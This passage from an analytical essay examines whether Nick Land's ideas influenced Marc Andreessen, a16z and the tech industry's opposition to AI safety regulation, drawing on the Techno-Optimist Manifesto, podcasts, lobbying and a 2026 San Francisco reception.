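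This sounds like a denial of influence, but Land also believes that the future acts on the present, so he may have meant that ideas reach him from whatever Silicon Valley is going to build. On either reading, he isn't claiming credit for the industry's opinions. d'Ancona nonetheless concludes that the people building our future "are listening to Nick Land". Apart from Andreessen's list, his evidence is mostly generalisations, such as the claim that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of Land's collected writings.

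Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* described Land as "back in the spotlight". Articles like these are good evidence that he had become famous, but they don't change what his inclusion in a 2023 reading list meant at the time. Andreessen's reported description of Land as his favourite philosopher would be stronger evidence of his regard for Land, because it goes beyond including him in a list.

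### The San Francisco reception

A Vice reporter attended the party for Land in February 2026. Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium, hosted it under the title "Nick Land Acknowledgement", in a mansion that reportedly belongs to David Holz, head of the AI image company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Sam Altman. Yarvin was a surprise guest. He and Land had never met before, although writers had paired them for more than a decade.

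Yarvin did most of the talking, while Land gave answers of a sentence or two. One questioner asked whether they still believed that "Cthulhu always swims left", a neoreactionary slogan meaning that society inevitably becomes more progressive. Land said he didn't and that he had never said it. He still supported the patchwork of microstates but thought nobody expected it soon. Outside, the podcaster Justin Murphy, who sounds much more like Andreessen than Land does, complained that the two were too negative, given that "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!"

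This is better evidence than another mention of the patron saints, because it places Land at an event with people who run technology companies and records what he said about politics there. It doesn't show how many of them agreed with him. One guest asked the reporter, "Do you actually like philosophy?", and much of the audience got out their phones while Yarvin was speaking. The New Yorker also covered the reception, in the profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, which Kritik Bakış republished. A party for invited admirers can't support that headline's claim about a whole industry. Vice makes an even larger claim, that Land's ideas have begun to influence the policies of "the most powerful people on Earth", but the article names no policy and never mentions Andreessen.

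## Did Land's ideas shape the tech industry's opposition to AI safety regulation?

Land's ideas probably did little to shape the tech industry's opposition to AI safety regulation. Andreessen had made nearly his whole case against AI regulation four months before the manifesto, without mentioning Land. The effective accelerationists (e/acc) did change how he talks about AI, and they may have passed on some of Land's vocabulary. Land has admirers elsewhere in the industry, but some of them are worried about AI.

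### What the manifesto says about AI

Andreessen gives AI only a few paragraphs. He calls it a "universal problem solver" that could deal with many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He then writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it been developed, are "a form of murder".

Andreessen's argument counts only the deaths that delaying AI would cause. Suppose a one-year delay caused a million people to die for lack of a treatment, but also cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people on Earth by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, the delay would prevent eight million deaths and cause one million. The numbers are invented, but they show that his argument works only if the risk of catastrophe is extremely small, and he doesn't argue for that in the manifesto. The argument also doesn't sound like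 Land, because it assumes that human lives are what matters.

Andreessen's manifesto puts "existential risk" first among twelve names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that he thinks has lasted six decades. The list also includes "sustainability", "de-growth" and "trust and safety", the industry's term for keeping harmful content and behaviour off its services. He says that many of the ideas behind the campaign come from Communism. He also blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should show a new technology is safe before they use it, for holding back nuclear power, and calls it "deeply immoral".

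The 404 Media headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* replaces Andreessen's word, "deceleration", with "regulation". In the manifesto, Andreessen mentions regulation by name only when he opposes "regulatory capture", in which companies bend the rules in their own favour.

Regulation and deceleration overlap but aren't the same. A law requiring months of testing before release would slow AI down, but one requiring companies to publish their test results might hardly slow it at all. A company could also decelerate voluntarily. Still, the headline fairly reflects Andreessen's position. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) also treated the essay as an attack on regulation, and a blunter one than Silicon Valley had produced in years.

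### How Land could have influenced him

Land's influence could have been direct, if reading him led Andreessen to oppose restraints on AI. In that case, Andreessen's discussions of regulation should include arguments peculiar to Land, such as that AI safety is an attempt to hold back capitalism itself, or that nobody can choose where it leads.

Land's influence on Andreessen could also have been indirect, with the e/acc founders adapting Land's ideas and Andreessen adapting theirs. In that case, Andreessen would have started using e/acc's slogans and its arguments from physics some time after he got to know the founders.

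Andreessen may instead have opposed regulation for other reasons and used Land's name as decoration. If so, his case against regulation should not depend on Land's ideas, and Land's name would appear in manifestos and podcasts but not in arguments meant for legislators. A mixture is also possible, because people often get their slogans and their arguments from different places.

### The case he had already made

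The best test of Land's influence is Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which considers five fears about AI and rejects four of them (Andreessen, 2023). He had policy in mind. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone "a profound category error". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI is code that people own and control. It "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also says that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis, and compares them to an apocalypse cult.

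Land believes nearly the opposite about machines, because he expects competition to give them drives of their own. This disagreement is more awkward for Andreessen because he writes in the manifesto that the techno-capital machine applies natural selection to ideas, and that the winning ideas become goods and services. If markets select among technologies much as evolution selects among animals, AI may be subject to the same process that gave animals their drives. Andreessen could answer that customers do the selecting and will choose machines that serve them. That seems right, though less so for qualities customers can't see.

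In the margins of a copy of the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out a different problem, which he calls "bait and switch". Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says that AI is only mathematics and wants nothing.

Andreessen answers most of the other fears with economics or with analogies to social media. He thinks any system for restricting what AI may say will keep growing, as he believes happened with content moderation. He expects automation to create jobs as fast as it destroys them, and he expects the owners of AI to sell it to everyone because that will make them the most money. He accepts one fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he argues that nearly all of those things are already crimes and that the police, the military and other defenders can use AI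 too.

Andreessen also uses economics to explain why people want AI regulated. In economists' account of Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in the big American banks but which he says left them bigger.

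Andreessen says the greatest risk is that "China wins global AI dominance". He credits his strategy, "We win, they lose", to Ronald Reagan. He wants companies of every size to build AI as fast as they can, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

This essay mentions neither Land nor techno-capital. It does mention five of the later patron saints: Adam Smith, Milton Friedman, Frédéric Bastiat, John von Neumann and the Pessimists Archive, which collects past panics about technology. Andreessen was evidently happy to name people he had learned from or agreed with, so Land's absence is strong evidence that he didn't need Land to oppose AI regulation, though he could have read him by then.

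The essay is less decisive evidence about e/acc's influence, because Andreessen had talked with the movement's founders on Twitter a few months earlier. But in the essay he doesn't use their ideas about thermodynamics or call himself an accelerationist, though he had called himself one in that conversation.

The main change by October was in Andreessen's language. In June he called developing AI "a moral obligation", and by October he was calling it murder to slow it down. 404 Media pointed out that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, had linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, and had echoed their talk of a struggle between accelerationists and "decels". This is good evidence that e/acc influenced how he wrote about AI. His policy views, as far as the manifesto reveals them, did not change.

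### What Andreessen and his firm say about Land

The strongest report of Andreessen's regard for Land is in the New Yorker profile that Kritik Bakış republished, which says that Andreessen called Land his "favorite philosopher" but not when or where. If he said it after the manifesto, the remark is weak evidence of how he formed his views on regulation. Whenever he said it, he could have admired Land without getting any policies from him.

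Andreessen had a good opportunity to explain what he owed to Land in his conversation with Ellis on Hermitix, which a16z reposted in August 2025. The firm's timecodes list a question about influential thinkers, about six minutes on AI regulation and another six on e/acc. Its description of the episode doesn't mention Land, but it is so short that it could easily have left him out even if they discussed him.

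Two months later, a16z released *Monitoring the Situation #3*, subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?" (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). Much of the episode is about home batteries and the electricity grid. In another part, two a16z partners and Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, discuss Land, whom the firm's blurb calls "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

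According to Summify's automatic summary, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, the a16z episode presented Land as "not directly driving Silicon Valley's actions". People in the industry supposedly pick up his catchy concepts without adopting his doctrines. The summary may have got the emphasis wrong, and investors have an obvious reason to play down the influence of an opponent of democracy. But a16z chose to make the episode, which suggests it isn't embarrassed by him.

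Lazzarin is the closest thing to a link between Land and the firm's views on AI policy. He also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he talked to Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, about whether anyone can or should steer AI. The firm still gives e/acc a platform, but Lazzarin's interest in Land doesn't show that he opposes a pause because of Land.

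To explain its opponents, a16z can draw on Thomas Sowell instead of Land. *Builders, Solvers and Cynics* (Danco, 2025), published on the firm's website twelve days after the Land episode, uses Sowell's *A Conflict of Visions*, "one of our favourite books we recommend at a16z", to explain hostility to technology. Sowell is also a patron saint in the manifesto, where Andreessen uses his ideas to describe both what techno-optimists believe and what they oppose.

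### Lobbying and political spending

Andreessen had access to lawmakers when he published the manifesto. Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and would host him as a "star guest" at an AI forum eight days later.

In 2024 Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The firm argued mainly that the bill would burden start-ups and hold open-source developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

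The firm then put money into elections. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The firm has also pressed for a federal AI law that would override many state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump pursued the same goal as the ban in December, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

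Andreessen had already made the arguments about start-ups and open source in June 2023. Lobbying itself is consistent with Land's ideas, since he thinks politics can slow capitalism down. But his ideas give a reason to oppose a16z's position on federal law. Land wants large states broken up, and he credits capitalism's breakout in Italy to rivalry between cities. A single national rule would remove much of that kind of rivalry.

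The comparison isn't exact, because a state can regulate any company that sells there, so an AI developer couldn't escape California's rules just by moving to Texas. Still, nothing in Land's politics explains a preference for federal rules over state ones. A company that sells in all fifty states has an obvious reason to want one set of rules, especially if it expects those rules to be lighter.

### Money, markets and China

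a16z and Land also differ on competition with China. Andreessen wants the United States to win, whereas Land, according to Sobchak, has described China's mix of communism and capitalism as the "greatest political engine of social and economic development" ever known. That view would give him little reason to care which country builds the most powerful AI first.

The firm's investments are the simplest explanation. 404 Media argued that Andreessen wants markets alone to decide how people use technology, which "favors venture capitalists like him over others". He is open about his stake. The June essay ends by saying of the engineers who build AI that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". Yet he suspects the motives of anyone paid to study AI risk and, as Jacobs noted, never questions his own.

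Andreessen's warning about regulatory capture is a serious argument. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't, so a costly rule may well protect them from competition. But the argument also suits him as an investor in start-ups, so it is hard to tell how much he is motivated by belief and how much by financial interest.

One way to separate Andreessen's free-market beliefs from his commercial interests is to look for places where they conflict. He writes that start-ups shouldn't "receive government assistance", which a purely self-interested investor would have no reason to volunteer. But he also wants the government to work "in concert" with private companies to beat China, and to use AI against problems from crime to malnutrition. That conflicts with his contempt for central planning, and it could mean a lot of public contracts for companies like the ones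 he funds. Free-market economics therefore explains most of his position on AI, and commercial interest helps explain the rest. Liberties calls the ideologies of Andreessen, Thiel and Musk "self-serving" but describes their vision as "not entirely in bad faith", which seems about right here.

Some people find this kind of explanation shallow. In *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode, a host quotes a New Republic article's complaint that superficial accounts of why tech billionaires support Trump "tend to fixate on issues like taxes and regulations". The hosts go on to discuss Land and the Dark Enlightenment. The complaint may be fair about support for Trump, which could have many causes, but it is much less persuasive about opposition to AI regulation, where companies' dislike of regulation is the obvious first explanation.

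### Land's readers elsewhere in the industry

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, sounds more like Land than Andreessen does. D'Ancona reports that Thiel identifies the Antichrist with a world state that would "highly regulate and stop these technologies". D'Ancona compares this to Land's warnings about "infinite government".

Thiel, however, seems to have reached this position differently. Liberties traces his political thought to Leo Strauss and the Nazi legal theorist Carl Schmitt without mentioning Land. It quotes a 2009 essay in which Thiel described "a deadly race between politics and technology", three years before Land's essay on the Dark Enlightenment. Thiel had also declared that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and D'Ancona says that Land and Yarvin loved the line. If there was influence between Thiel and Land on this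 subject, some of it went from Thiel to Land.

Land has readers inside the AI companies. At the San Francisco reception in February 2026, a crowd of mostly young people followed him outside to a fire pit, and many said they worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. The New Yorker's reporter, in the article that Kritik Bakış republished, thought they saw him as a prophet. But they asked about human destiny and whether to have children, and their questions didn't suggest "particularly right-wing sympathies". The article doesn't include any of their views on AI regulation.

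Being interested in Land evidently doesn't commit anyone to opposing safety rules, since some of his admirers are frightened of AI. Grimes, who sat next to him at the fire pit, asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends and said she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop". Elon Musk wrote after the party that he had "unfortunately missed" it, and Land told Sobchak that Musk had formerly been "one of the most vocal AI doomers".

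Land could affect AI safety without influencing any lobbyist, by persuading the people who build AI that they have no real choice. He told Sobchak that "the only agency that remains is alignment", by which he meant cooperating with the process instead of resisting it. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting machines to do what people intend, so Land has reversed its meaning. An engineer who believed him might decide that safety work was pointless. The New Yorker's article suggests a similar mood around the fire pit, but it doesn't identify anyone who has changed what they work on because of Land.
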